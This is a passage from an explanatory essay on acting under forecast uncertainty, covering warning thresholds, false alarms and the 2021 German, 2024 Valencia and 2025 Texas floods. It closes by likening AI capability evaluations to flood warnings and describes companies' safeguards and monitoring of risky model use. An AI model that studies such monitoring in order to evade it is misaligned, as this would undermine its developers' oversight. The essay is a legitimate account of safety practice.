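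The researchers also measured behaviour only among people who considered the warning relevant. If the description of damage persuaded more people that the warning was relevant to them, the analysis would have missed that benefit. Everyone in the experiment had chosen to install a weather app, opened the warning and completed a survey, so they were probably more attentive than most residents.

The field experiment is better evidence of what happens when a weather service adds a line about damage to a warning that already contains advice. Participants reported their own behaviour, but they were reporting on a storm that was happening or about to happen. The surveys are better evidence on warnings that would otherwise give only a wind speed. Neither is enough to decide how to warn people about the most dangerous storms. In his thesis, Weyrich recommends using impact-based warnings with advice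 only for very severe weather, but no very severe wind occurred during the field experiment.

### Warnings that disagree

Residents often receive more than one warning. In Switzerland, public and private weather services each issue their own, and the colours, levels and wording can differ. After a severe rainstorm there, Weyrich ran an online experiment in which people saw pairs of warnings of varying consistency. People who saw inconsistent pairs thought the information was of lower quality and were less likely to say they would protect themselves, and this likelihood fell further as the inconsistency increased.

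If one service issues a red warning and another a yellow one, it may be sensible for a reader who believes both equally to be less worried than someone who has seen two red warnings. But people may also lose trust in both services, or wait for a third opinion while the floodwater rises.

Two services with the same forecast can still differ on whether to issue a warning. Suppose both give a town a 40% chance of flooding, but one issues a warning at 30% and the other at 50%. Residents get a warning from only one service, and may assume that one of the two has made a mistake. If both published the percentage, residents would see that the forecasts are the same and only the thresholds differ.

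A single service can also seem to contradict itself as its forecasts improve. In her doctoral dissertation, Burgeno tested whether changing forecasts reduce trust and whether stating the uncertainty protects it. She asked people to decide whether to close schools before a snowstorm, using a series of forecasts that sometimes changed. Heinrich and colleagues, citing Burgeno and Joslyn (2023), report that numerical probabilities can help overcome the harm from inconsistent forecasts.

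Stating the uncertainty gives forecasters less reason to delay an update just to appear consistent. If they say on Monday that it will snow on Thursday, and on Tuesday that it won't, one of the forecasts must be wrong. If they instead give a 60% chance of snow on Monday and 25% on Tuesday, a head teacher can see that snow has become less likely but might still close the school.

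## Do false alarms make people ignore later warnings?

A head teacher who closes a school for snow that never falls may hesitate to close it next time. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect, after Aesop's fable of a shepherd boy whose false alarms led villagers to ignore him. Some forecasters conclude that they should warn less often, which follows only if people respond less when more warnings are false, and if this does more harm than missing more hazards would.

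Researchers usually measure false alarms with the false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings not followed by an event. In Finley's table it was 72 out of 100. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) gives a ratio of 74% for American tornado warnings over the previous five years.

Response can fall a long way before extra warnings do more harm than good. In the earlier example of a town with 16 floods, warning at a 60% chance caught six floods, and 40% of the warnings were false. Warning at a 20% chance caught all 16, but 73% of the warnings were false. Suppose 80% of residents respond to warnings issued at 60%. Ten floods arrive without a warning, so on average only 30% of residents have acted when a flood comes. Warning at 20% gets more people to act in time as long as more than 30% respond, though they also spend more on needless precautions.

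### A laboratory test with icy roads

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, tested the effect with their road-salting task. Psychology students, aged 19 on average, saw forecasts for 60 nights and a computer's advice on whether to salt. Salting cost $1,000 and a freeze on unsalted roads cost $5,000, so salting saved money on average when the chance of a freeze was above 20%.

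The roads froze on 18 nights. Some groups had a computer that advised salting when the chance of freezing reached 10%, and for others the threshold was 20%, 30% or 40%. Half of the groups also saw each night's chance of freezing. The last two columns show the average nightly cost of the students' choices, calculated from the chance of freezing to remove the effect of luck.

| Computer advises salting at | False alarms | False-alarm ratio | Freezes missed | Cost with advice only | Cost with advice and percentages |
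|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38 of 56 | 68% | 0 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 29 of 45 | 64% | 2 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 18 of 30 | 60% | 6 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 8 of 15 | 53% | 11 | $1,042 | $997 |

Among students who saw only the advice, those with the most false alarms did worst, and no better than students who had no advice. Cutting the false alarm ratio from 68% to 60% reduced their costs by about 5%. But cost, trust and willingness to follow the advice did not differ reliably between the 20% and 30% thresholds. Showing the percentages alongside the advice at the 20% threshold saved $59 a night, more than any change of threshold did.

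Students generally trusted the advice more when it produced fewer false alarms, but those whose computer waited for a 40% chance were among the least influenced by it. Measuring trust alone would therefore not have shown how the advice affected behaviour.

The experiment tested only false-alarm ratios from 53% to 68%, so it cannot show what happens when false alarms become rare. The computer with the 10% threshold also gave poor advice on nights with a 10–19% chance, when salting was not worth the money, so students were right to ignore it then. In an earlier version of the task, students followed the advice for an average of only three nights before giving up on it, too few to learn how often it was wrong.

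PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015) extends the findings to how the public responds to warnings of snowstorms and icy roads. This is a large extrapolation, because the findings come from students who salted imaginary roads for a few dollars.

### Tornado deaths and local false alarms

Evidence from real disasters suggests a larger effect. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties from American tornadoes since 1986 in areas with different false-alarm ratios, adjusting for tornado strength, how common tornadoes were and how much warning people had.

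When the false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between an area and the average, tornadoes killed 12–29% more people and injured 14–32% more. The economists judged that false alarms and lead time had about equal effects on casualties. On those figures, forecasters would not save lives by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to reduce false alarms. Simmons later told The Christian Science Monitor that reducing false alarms still had merit (*Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*).

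This is the most worrying evidence for the cry-wolf effect because it concerns deaths and injuries. But casualty records do not show who heard a warning and ignored it. Some other difference between areas that the economists did not allow for could also explain why places with more false alarms had more casualties.

### Surveys that disagree

In *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) linked both false alarms and missed events to lower trust in the National Weather Service. They linked lower trust, in turn, to a weaker response to a hypothetical warning. If misses also damage trust, a forecaster who raises the threshold for issuing warnings to protect the service's reputation may lose some of the benefit through additional misses.

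Two other teams compared people's answers with the official record for their county. Trainor and colleagues telephoned people within about a month of a tornado or tornado warning. For *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), Lim, Liu and Egnoto ran four online surveys in the south-eastern United States.

| | Trainor and colleagues | Lim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 804 people after 17 events, 2008–10 | About 4,000 people in 12 states, 2016 |
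| What people believed | 65% rated the frequency of false alarms 1 or 2 out of 10 | Average estimate of 39% |
| Official false-alarm ratio | Above 50% in most areas | About 87% on average |
| People took less action where the official ratio was higher | Yes | No |
| People took less action if they believed the ratio was higher | No | No, they took slightly more |

In both studies, people greatly underestimated how often false alarms happened, and their beliefs were almost unrelated to the local record. One reason is that people define a false alarm differently from the weather service. If a tornado touches down ten miles away but inside the warned area, the service counts a hit, while a resident who saw only rain may count a false alarm. Another resident may think the warning was accurate because the storm brought hail. In the south-eastern surveys, people's estimates of false alarms were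 almost unrelated to their estimates of accuracy.

The teams disagree about whether false alarms change behaviour. In the telephone survey, a rise of ten percentage points in a county's false-alarm ratio was associated with about 18% lower odds of taking any protective action. If 60% of people would otherwise have acted, that would reduce the share to about 55%. The same rise was associated with about 39% lower odds of sheltering instead of doing nothing.

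The online surveys are hard to reconcile with an effect that large. Their published results suggest that a ten-point rise could plausibly lower the odds of acting by about 6% at most, and might raise them.

Oddly, people in the telephone survey seemed to respond to a ratio they could not estimate, perhaps because they remembered particular sirens without keeping count. But the 804 respondents lived in only 17 places, so a few unusual ones could have produced the result, and only 11% of the households sampled took part. Trainor and colleagues urge significant caution. The online surveys covered many more counties, but they relied on memories of a past tornado, which may have faded more.

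Someone who follows every warning closely will notice more of the false ones and may also be quicker to shelter. This could explain the finding that people who believed there had been more false alarms also acted more, so it does not mean that false alarms are helpful.

### False alarms compared with misses

Trainor and colleagues' figures allow a rough test of the flood example, in which lowering the threshold from 60% to 20% raised the false-alarm ratio by 33 points. If 80% of residents responded before, about 67% would respond afterwards based on the estimate for any protective action, or about 44% based on the more pessimistic estimate for sheltering. Both are well above 30%, the response rate at which the lower threshold would stop getting more people to act in time.

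This test applies tornado results to floods in an invented town. The lower threshold does better partly because the extra warnings cover ten more of the 16 floods. Lowering the threshold gains less where forecasters already warn of most events.

Warnings of American tornadoes between 1986 and 2002 reduced injuries by over 40% at some lead times, although their effect on deaths was mixed. Suppose each tornado injures ten people without a warning and six with one. Warning of 80 tornadoes out of 100 instead of 70 would then reduce injuries from 720 to 680. But if the extra warnings raised the false-alarm ratio by one standard deviation, Simmons and Sutter's figures imply that injuries would rise by 14% to 32%, to between 775 and 898. If the ratio rose by only a tenth of a standard deviation, there would be between about 690 and 702 injuries, still below 720.

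A missed event usually does far more harm to the people it affects than one more false alarm. The cry-wolf effect can still matter, because it may slightly weaken the response to every later warning. Forecasters therefore need to know how many more events a lower warning threshold would catch, and how many more false alarms it would cause.

### Choosing a threshold when people dislike false alarms

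Roulston and Smith (2004) added the cry-wolf effect to the cost-loss rule in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*. They began with the fable, assuming that six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10 when they answer the boy's call, and that a wolf would kill about three sheep worth $200 each. Answering costs $60 and a wolf would cost about $600, so the boy should shout if the chance of a wolf is at least 10%, even though up to 90% of his alarms might then be false. In the fable, the villagers stopped responding after only about two thirds of his alarms had been false.

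In the model, only a fraction q of people respond to a warning. When a flood has probability p, the average cost to a person who is warned is q × C + (1 − q) × p × L, with C and L as in the cost-loss rule. Raising the warning threshold makes warnings more reliable, so q rises, but more floods occur without a warning.

Suppose a household can spend £200 to prevent £2,000 of flood damage, so its own threshold for acting is a 10% chance of flooding. In the simplest version of the model, every forecast probability from 0% to 100% is equally common, and the share of people who respond to a warning equals the probability at which warnings are issued. The table shows a household's average cost per forecast, including forecasts that lead to no warning.

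| Warning threshold | False-alarm ratio | Share who respond | Average cost | Average cost if everyone responded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 10% | £919 | £190 |
| 30% | 35% | 30% | £769 | £230 |
| 59% | 21% | 59% | £664 | £430 |
| 80% | 10% | 80% | £744 | £680 |

The best warning threshold is (2c + √(4c² − 6c + 3))/3, where c is the cost-loss ratio. For these households it is 59%, almost six times what it would be if everyone responded to warnings. Roulston and Smith note that the Met Office used a threshold of about 60% for early warnings of severe weather, and suggest that people's intolerance of false alarms could justify it.

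Persuading people to respond can also save more money than moving the threshold. In the table, raising the threshold from 10% to 59% saves £255, but getting everyone to respond at 10% would save £729.

The 59% figure depends on a harsh assumption about how people respond to false alarms. Under that assumption, nine in ten households ignore warnings issued at the 10% threshold, even though fewer than half of those warnings are false. Roulston and Smith also tried milder and stronger intolerance of false alarms, and forecasts in which high probabilities were rare, as they usually are for severe weather. When high probabilities were rare and people were very intolerant, raising the threshold reduced costs by less than 5%. The largest savings came when people were only moderately intolerant and high probabilities were fairly common.

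They acknowledge that the link between false alarms and response is poorly understood. They also assume in their model that missed events do not make people less likely to respond to later warnings, but the survey by Ripberger and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this.

### Near misses

*False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023), a briefing note, defines a near miss as an event without a warning that could have caused harm but did not. Residents can also narrowly escape harm after a warning. Suppose a river rises to within ten centimetres of people's doorsteps and then falls. A resident who decides that the house never floods may ignore the next warning, while a neighbour who thinks about what another ten centimetres would have done may leave earlier.

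Both have correctly learned that the houses stay dry at that river level, but they would be wrong to assume that the houses will stay dry at a higher one.

The south-eastern surveys offer weak evidence of such reassurance. When Lim and colleagues asked people why they had not acted on a tornado alert, 868 chose the answer that a previous experience indicated they were not in danger, compared with 459 who said they had not believed the alert was accurate. The answers do not show whether the experience was a narrow escape, a false alarm or many years in a safe place.

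A warning centre could at least tell residents how close the water came. "The river stopped ten centimetres below your doorsteps" is less reassuring than "no homes flooded".

### Explaining a false alarm afterwards

The briefing note advises telling the public the reasons for false alarms and near misses. When Trainor and colleagues wrote in 2015, the National Weather Service had no official or informal way to tell people that a tornado warning had been a false alarm, or why.

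People come up with their own explanations for false alarms. When Trainor and colleagues asked what a false alarm was, 41% described a reasonable warning of something that then did not happen. Another 35% described a warning without good cause, and some of them suspected lies. Explaining a false alarm might persuade some of this second group that the forecaster had acted reasonably, but it might not change what they do, because people's definitions did not predict whether they took protective action.

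In an earlier road-salting experiment, students did no better when researchers told them in advance how the computer chose its advice and why following it would benefit them in the long run. An explanation after a real storm may work differently, since people then want to know what happened.

Many people seem willing to listen to warnings after a false alarm. Lim and colleagues found that people reported much more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during a warning, and no more anger. About 58% said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, though 44% said they would be more critical of those warnings.

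A useful explanation would include the original probability and what changed. For example, the centre could say, "We gave a 40% chance of flooding. The heaviest rain fell 15 kilometres west of the town, and the river peaked below the road." If a faulty gauge caused the false alarm, the centre should say so, because blaming the weather would confirm some people's suspicion that they are being lied to.

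## Where did responses fail in recent floods?

Floods killed about 190 people in Germany in July 2021, more than 230 in and around Valencia in October 2024, and at least 136 in the Texas Hill Country in July 2025. Forecasters had warned of dangerous weather before all three. Investigators have tried to establish who knew what and when, and several of the resulting cases are still open.

### Western Germany, July 2021

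Thieken, Bubeck and colleagues (2023), in *Performance of the flood warning system in Germany in July 2021*, note that the European flood system and Germany's weather service, DWD, had forecast the storm from Sunday 11 July. The worst flooding began on Wednesday evening. Their timeline draws on official warnings and press reports, and covers the district of Ahrweiler, where most of the victims died, and neighbouring Euskirchen.

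| When | Who | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July | Forecasters | The European system and DWD forecast the storm |
| 12 July, about 5 p.m. | Euskirchen district | Warns the public to expect 200 millimetres of rain |
| 14 July, 2–3 p.m. | Ahrweiler district | Sends a flood warning through a phone app |
| 7.35 p.m. | Ahrweiler district | Warns that the River Ahr will rise above 5 metres |
| 8.30 p.m. | Residents of Altenahr | Houses are half under water |
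| 10.40 p.m. | Residents of Altenahr | Houses are floating away |
| 11.09 p.m. | Ahrweiler district | Declares an emergency and tells people within 50 metres of the river to leave |

A once-in-a-century flood reaches about 3.7 metres at Altenahr, so a forecast of more than 5 metres meant a disaster. Yet the advice sent with it was to avoid cellars and underground car parks, keep off flooded streets and clear the drains. By the time the district told people to leave, going outside was dangerous. Helicopters rescued more than 330 people from roofs and trees.

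In most German states, the elected head of the district decides whether to declare an emergency. These politicians are not required to have training in disaster management. Their districts usually have to pay the costs, which may give the politicians a reason to wait, although Thieken and colleagues give no evidence that money delayed the decision in Ahrweiler.

Some people needed much more notice than others. Twelve people died in a flooded home run by Lebenshilfe, an organisation for people with disabilities. According to minutes from the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, the organisation's representative blamed only the late warning, saying it left no time to evacuate. But the home was in the area that a once-in-a-century flood would cover. Because its residents took time to move and could die if left there, an earlier, less certain forecast might have justified evacuating them.

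### What residents understood

Between August and October 2021, Thieken and colleagues ran an online survey of people in the affected areas. They analysed answers from 1,315 people, 892 in North Rhine-Westphalia and 423 in Rhineland-Palatinate, the state that includes Ahrweiler.

| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Received no warning, North Rhine-Westphalia | 35% |
| Received no warning, Rhineland-Palatinate | 29% |
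| Did not expect very severe flooding | 85% of those warned |
| Did not know how to protect themselves | 46% of those warned |
| Did not find the warning credible | 9% of those warned |

Out of every 100 respondents, about 67 received a warning and only about 10 expected a flood as severe as the one that came. Only 29% of those warned thought there would be little or no problem, so the 85% includes people who expected something in between.

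Few of the people who received a warning disbelieved it, even though warnings of heavy rain in parts of the region the week before had not been followed by a serious flood. Most seem to have accepted that a flood was coming but underestimated its size. Some respondents did say that constant Covid-19 messages had made them pay less attention to the main warning app.

The advice they read did little to correct this. Only about a third of the press reports that mentioned warnings included advice on what to do. One newspaper suggested moving belongings in the cellar to higher shelves, which would have put anyone who did so too late in the most dangerous room of the house.

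Few respondents did nothing, about the same share as in earlier floods. But people who had deep water in their homes felt that their efforts had prevented little damage. Experience helped people know what to do more than warnings did. On a six-point scale of this knowledge, people who received an official warning scored about 0.3 points higher than those who received none, after adjustment for other differences. People who had been through at least four earlier floods scored 1.5 points higher than those who had been through none.

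The 2021 flood also developed fast, which makes warning harder. In Germany's slow river floods of 2006, 2011 and 2013, only about 5–10% of affected people in most states had received no warning. In the fast floods of 2002, 2010 and 2016, the share who had received no warning was similar to that in 2021. But the typical resident in 2016 had only an hour's notice, while forecasters saw the 2021 storm coming days ahead.

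Thieken and colleagues recruited respondents mainly through Facebook, and only seven of those who gave their age were over 80, although older people were overrepresented among the dead. Respondents also described what they had expected when they already knew what had happened. Their answers are therefore better evidence of why survivors underestimated the flood than of why other people died.

### Could quicker action have saved lives on the Ahr?

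In April 2024, prosecutors in Koblenz dropped their investigation of Jürgen Pföhler, who had headed Ahrweiler district during the 2021 flood, and another member of its crisis team. DW's *German prosecutors drop probe over 2021 deadly flooding* (2024) reports that the prosecutors found too little evidence that quicker action would have prevented the deaths. Rhein-Zeitung's *Eltern trauern um Tochter* reports that they also held that the officials could not have foreseen, in concrete terms, such an extreme flood.

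For Altenahr, the timeline partly supports the first reason. An evacuation order at 7.35 p.m. would have given people there less than an hour to leave. Towns downstream, such as Bad Neuenahr-Ahrweiler, had more time, so the same order could have done more good there.

A criminal case also needs stronger evidence than a decision about how to warn people in future does. If an earlier order would have given each of 100 victims a 30% chance of escaping, it would have saved about 30 of them, but prosecutors could not show that any particular victim would probably have lived.

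The parents of Johanna Orth, a 22-year-old who died in Bad Neuenahr-Ahrweiler, tried to force a trial. In May 2026 a Koblenz court rejected their application as inadmissible because its 4,208 pages lacked a self-contained account of the forecasts, river levels and warnings. The court did not decide whether the prosecutors had judged the evidence correctly. The parents then took the case to Germany's constitutional court in October, their lawyer told the press (Rhein-Zeitung, *Nach Katastrophe*). *Duty to press charges in the Ahr Valley proceedings* (Hecken, 2024) cites a professor of criminal law who believes prosecutors had to bring charges, but Hecken is the parents' lawyer and is arguing for their side.

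Pföhler also faces a disciplinary case, which Rhein-Zeitung's *Ahrtal-Flutkatastrophe* (2026) reported on 2 December. A state ministry wants to take away his pension for breaches of duty during the flood, according to Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Nach Ahrtal-Flut*. A disciplinary court can judge whether he did his job without having to decide whether doing it better would have saved a particular person.

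### Valencia, October 2024

On 29 October 2024, people in the province of Valencia received a phone alert only after the water had reached many of them.

| When | Who | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| By 8 a.m. | Forecasters | Spain's weather agency, AEMET, issues a red warning, its highest level, for parts of the province |
| Later that day | Regional officials | Discuss a phone alert at an emergency coordination centre and discard a draft that ordered people to stay indoors |
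| Before 8.11 p.m. | Residents | The Poyo ravine overflows into streets, garages and ground floors |
| 8.11 p.m. | Regional officials | Send an alert that advises people to avoid travelling |

*Dos años después de la DANA, la Justicia aún busca respuestas* (Infobae, 2026) gives the death toll of the DANA flood as 233, while *La jueza de la dana cierra el curso judicial* (Marco, 2026) gives 231. Two years after the flood, no court had decided who, if anyone, was criminally responsible.

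Judge Nuria Ruiz Tobarra is investigating Salomé Pradas, the regional minister then in charge of emergencies, and Emilio Argüeso, her deputy for emergencies. La Nueva España's *La jueza de la dana cree que la "tesis exculpatoria" de Mazón* (2026) describes a September 2026 order in which the judge criticised officials for delaying the alert with "absurd" legal arguments about ordering people to stay indoors. She also found it incomprehensible that they had not warned people earlier by other means.

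The judge added that people were especially unaware of the danger in places where it was not raining. Residents often check a warning by looking outside, which would have falsely reassured them in those places. Some may have known about AEMET's red warning, but people can easily confuse a weather warning with an instruction from civil protection, as many did in the Canary Islands survey.

Carlos Mazón, then the region's president, disputes any responsibility. In March 2026, the regional high court declined to investigate him, reasoning that he had no legal duty to protect the victims and so his absence that day was not a crime. His lawyer later argued that any delay linked to Mazón could only have begun at 8 p.m., eleven minutes before the alert. The lawyer also reviewed 42 deaths and argued that the alert would not have prevented most of them, because it did not tell people to go upstairs.

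The judge replied that this argument counted against Pradas, who was legally in charge and had authorised the message. If the lawyer is right about the wording, sending the same text hours earlier could still have failed to help many people on ground floors, though it might have stopped someone from driving home along a flooding road. Even the discarded order to stay indoors would have needed advice to move upstairs.

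In October 2026 the judge wrote that there were "clear indications" that Pradas and Argüeso could have prevented deaths in La Torre, a district on the southern edge of Valencia city (RTVE's *La jueza de la dana ve "claros indicios* (2026)). This is an investigating judge's assessment, not a verdict. She also ordered new evidence, according to Europa Press' *La jueza de la dana ve "claros indicios" de que las muertes* (2026).

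*La estrategia de Mazón* (La Nueva España, 2026) reports that the court asked Meta, the owner of WhatsApp, to recover messages deleted from the account of Mazón's former chief of staff, but that this proved impossible. Without the messages, it will be harder to establish what officials told each other while the water rose.

### The Texas Hill Country, July 2025

The Guadalupe River flooded in the early hours of a public holiday. Twenty-eight of the people who died were at Camp Mystic, a Christian summer camp for girls: 25 campers, two teenage counsellors and the owner, Richard Eastland.

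| When | Who | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 3 July, afternoon | Forecasters | The National Weather Service issues a flood watch |
| 4 July, 1.14 a.m. | Forecasters | The service issues a flash flood warning for part of Kerr County |
| Overnight | Camp owners | Follow the warnings but leave children in low-lying cabins, an investigator alleges |
| 4.03 a.m. | Forecasters | The service declares a flash flood emergency |
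| Before dawn | Campers and residents | The river floods the camp and other places along its banks |

Brant Johnston of the Texas Rangers, the state's investigative police, made the allegation about the owners in applications for search warrants. He also wrote that the camp had inadequate emergency plans, held no drills or training, and had too few adult counsellors in some cabins (CBS News' *Texas investigators seek evidence of manslaughter, negligent homicide in 27 flood deaths*). Several people connected with the camp had refused to speak to him. Prosecutors had not charged anyone when the warrants became public in September 2026. More than a dozen families are suing the camp and its leaders (KUT News' *Camp Mystic under investigation for manslaughter, other criminal charges* (2026)).

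A committee of the Texas legislature had already investigated the camp's preparations, and its 115-page report came out in June 2026. *Report heading to Texas leaders cites Camp Mystic emergency planning failures* (Gainey, 2026) describes the report as troubling. The committee found that the camp lacked the written emergency plans the state required and had no adequate evacuation plan, according to FOX 4's *Texas Rangers execute search warrants in Camp Mystic deadly flood probe*.

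Without a plan, the people in charge have to decide during the emergency how likely a flood must be before they evacuate. Moving sleeping children uphill in a storm carries some risk, but the possible loss is so great that even a small chance of flooding would justify it. A rule agreed in advance, such as moving everyone out of the lowest cabins at the first flash flood warning, would have spared the owners this decision at 2 a.m. It would also have meant waking the children on nights when a warning came but the river did not flood.

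Legislators say they have already passed laws dealing with all but one of the failings they found (Nogueras Ramos, 2026, *Texas lawmakers issue final Camp Mystic investigative report*). Whether those laws protect children will depend on camps practising their plans at night, with the staff they actually have.

The camp accounts for only 28 of at least 136 deaths. The others died elsewhere along the river, so the camp's lack of a plan does not explain their deaths. Explaining them would require a separate record of when local officials received the forecasters' warnings, what they did next, and whether alerts woke people who were asleep.

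### Which link failed?

The table compares the three floods at each point where a response could have failed. For Texas, it covers only Camp Mystic.

| Possible failure | Western Germany | Valencia | Camp Mystic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Forecasters saw the storm days ahead | Forecasters issued a red warning about 12 hours before the phone alert | Forecasters issued a flood watch the day before |
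| Uncertainty | How high small rivers would rise | Which places would flood, and when | How high the river would rise overnight |
| Scale | Rain totals for large areas | Floods reached places where it was not raining | A warning for part of a county, not for particular cabins |
| Decision to alert | Ahrweiler declared an emergency at 11.09 p.m. | Officials sent no phone alert until 8.11 p.m. | Forecasters did send warnings |
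| Delivery | About a third of respondents got no warning | The alert came after flooding had begun | The owners allegedly saw warnings, but the children relied on them |
| Response | Most people acted, but few expected a severe flood | The alert advised against travel, and allegedly did not mention going upstairs | No adequate evacuation plan, and children stayed in low cabins |

Investigators would need the predictions made before the flood to blame the forecast. If most ensemble runs predicted river levels on the Ahr well below the houses until the evening, better modelling would have helped. Researchers have found that radar tended to underestimate the rain in July 2021, which would also have made predicted river levels too low.

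The mismatch of scale that troubled people on the Vidourle also mattered in Germany. Federal forecasters warned of rain, while the states were responsible for predicting floods, and the press mostly repeated the rain warnings. A resident who reads "200 millimetres" cannot easily tell whether their home will flood. In the survey, people considered the height and timing of the water more important than the amount of rain. A map of the streets likely to flood would have been more useful to them, even if its edges were uncertain.

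In the University of Potsdam's *Better to Have a Warning!*, Thieken says that warnings also misled the authorities by failing to reflect the extent of the flood, and that some officials therefore declared emergencies too late. This plausibly explains delays before 7.35 p.m. on 14 July. It is less convincing afterwards, because the district was then telling the public that the river would pass 5 metres but took another three and a half hours to tell anyone to leave. The strongest evidence of failure in Ahrweiler therefore concerns the district's decision and advice.

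In Valencia, knowing when officials learned that the ravine was overflowing would help to show whether they decided slowly or lacked information. If they knew at 6 p.m., investigators would need to explain the two hours of discussion. If they learned only just before the alert, investigators should look harder at how the readings reached them. The delay over the legal wording also resembles what happened to the Managers on the Vidourle, who lost their basis for acting when the procedure did not fit the situation.

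The Rangers want phone records that could show what Camp Mystic's leaders knew and when. An unopened warning would suggest that delivery failed. Messages in which the leaders discussed the river but decided to wait would suggest that the decision was at fault, and messages saying that they could not reach the cabins would suggest a lack of staff or preparation.

It is harder to establish whether a warning would have changed what residents did. Researchers could compare warned and unwarned neighbours who had the same depth of water. Thieken and colleagues found no detectable link between the source or content of a warning and how much damage people thought they had prevented. But they controlled for people's knowledge of what to do, which a good warning improves, so the analysis could hide part of the benefit. It also considered only damage, and a warning that doesn't reduce damage may still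 save lives.

### An early warning, and the problem of hindsight

Euskirchen district made a good decision under the same uncertainty when it warned the public on 12 July. About two days before the flood, it told people to expect 200 millimetres of rain, while most other districts waited until the 14th. Nobody could yet know which valleys would flood, but a public warning that early has little downside and gives people time to move a car, check on an elderly relative or cancel a camping trip.

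Euskirchen still suffered heavily, and there is no good evidence of how many residents acted on the warning. Issuing it was reasonable, and would have been even if the rain had fallen 50 kilometres away, although people might then have remembered it as a false alarm.

Inquiries rarely examine a decision of that kind, because they start with a disaster and work backwards. Suppose a district receives 50 forecasts over the years, each giving a 10% chance of a severe flood, and five floods follow. An inquiry into one of those floods will find a forecast that clearly mentioned the danger, but nobody holds an inquiry into the 45 identical forecasts that no flood followed. At the Colne Barrier, for example, a forecast gave a 33% chance of flooding, but no flood followed.

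Some people who waited were wrong to, but whether waiting is right depends on the forecast and the threshold for acting. When the forecast chance of a flood is 10%, a district that evacuates its valley at 20% is right to wait, while a care home that moves its residents at 5% is right to move them. An inquiry may wrongly condemn the district if a flood follows, and a newspaper may wrongly mock the care home if none does. County emergency managers in America made the same mistake when they judged decisions by their outcomes.

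Hindsight can also make an event look less foreseeable than it was. In the state parliament's inquiry into the Ahr flood, the governing parties called the disaster unique and therefore not foreseeable, according to Aussiedlerbote's *Thousands of pages on disaster*. They nevertheless criticised Pföhler for poor preparation and a late warning. Both views can be right, because an official can prepare for a dangerous flood without foreseeing the river's exact height. The official should have acted if the chance of serious harm had passed the threshold for the action in question.

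An inquiry could guard against both errors by collecting every similar forecast from the previous ten years, including those that no flood followed, and asking what the official did each time. It should also judge each decision on what the official had seen by then. For Ahrweiler, that would mean judging the response to Monday's rain forecast much more leniently than the response to the river forecast at 7.35 p.m. on Wednesday, which was clearly serious at the time.

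Saxony, in eastern Germany, has removed some of this judgement by declaring an emergency automatically when a flood forecast passes the highest warning level. Under such a rule, Ahrweiler could have declared its emergency about three and a half hours earlier, based on the forecast of more than 5 metres. The rule will sometimes trigger an emergency for a flood that never arrives, and Thieken and colleagues say researchers still need to study how well it works. But a district head who follows it can defend a false alarm, as can a council that agreed its threshold before the winter.

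## Do these findings apply to uncertain evaluations of AI systems?

Companies that build the most advanced AI systems, or models, have rules similar to Saxony's. If a model reaches a certain level of ability in, say, computer hacking, the company's policy requires stronger safeguards. But this kind of ability is harder to measure than a river level, and companies have repeatedly had to decide what to do while their tests were inconclusive.

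### Who warns, who decides and who is at risk

A capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something, especially something dangerous. Testers may ask a model exam questions about viruses, set it hacking challenges, or have experts try to get harmful instructions out of it. Whoever decides whether to release the model, and with what safeguards, can then treat the results as a warning.

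| | Flood | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Who produces the evidence | Forecasting centre | The company's own testers, sometimes with outside ones |
| Who decides | Emergency manager or mayor | The company's leaders, or a government with the legal power |
| What they can do | Close roads, order an evacuation | Add safeguards, limit access, delay or cancel the release |
| Who bears the result | Residents and businesses | Users whose work the safeguards interrupt, and anyone a misused model could harm |

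An internal council at Google DeepMind reviews test results and makes release decisions, according to the company's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025).

A capability evaluation is more like an inspection of a flood bank than a river forecast. An engineer who finds a weak bank knows that a high river could break through, but not when the river will next be high. Similarly, a test may show that a model could help someone attack a power station, but not whether anyone will try.

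### Safeguards before proof

In May 2025, Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model with stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Its policy requires these safeguards once a model can significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company explains that it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed them. It could not rule out the need because the model had done clearly better than its predecessor on some relevant tests, and some outside testers had found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried.

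The safeguards included programs that block certain information about biological weapons, rewards for people who found ways round them, and tighter security against theft of the model. Anthropic had decided on this approach after launching the previous model, partly to be ready and partly to practise. It also kept the option of removing the safeguards if further tests showed they were unnecessary.

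OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has made similar decisions under its own policy, the Preparedness Framework. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, which carries out multi-step tasks, as "High" for biological and chemical danger. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* says the company lacked definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Fortune (2025) reported that the safeguards included refusing suspicious requests and flagging others for expert review.

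In February 2026, OpenAI treated a model as High for hacking for the first time. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, OpenAI again lacked definitive evidence but could not rule out that this programming model had reached the threshold. Automatic monitors sent high-risk requests to a less capable model, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*.

### From "cannot rule out" to "Critical"

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached "Critical", the level above High. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from only a broad goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter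 security rules, and began monitoring for risky actions whenever Astra was used as an agent.

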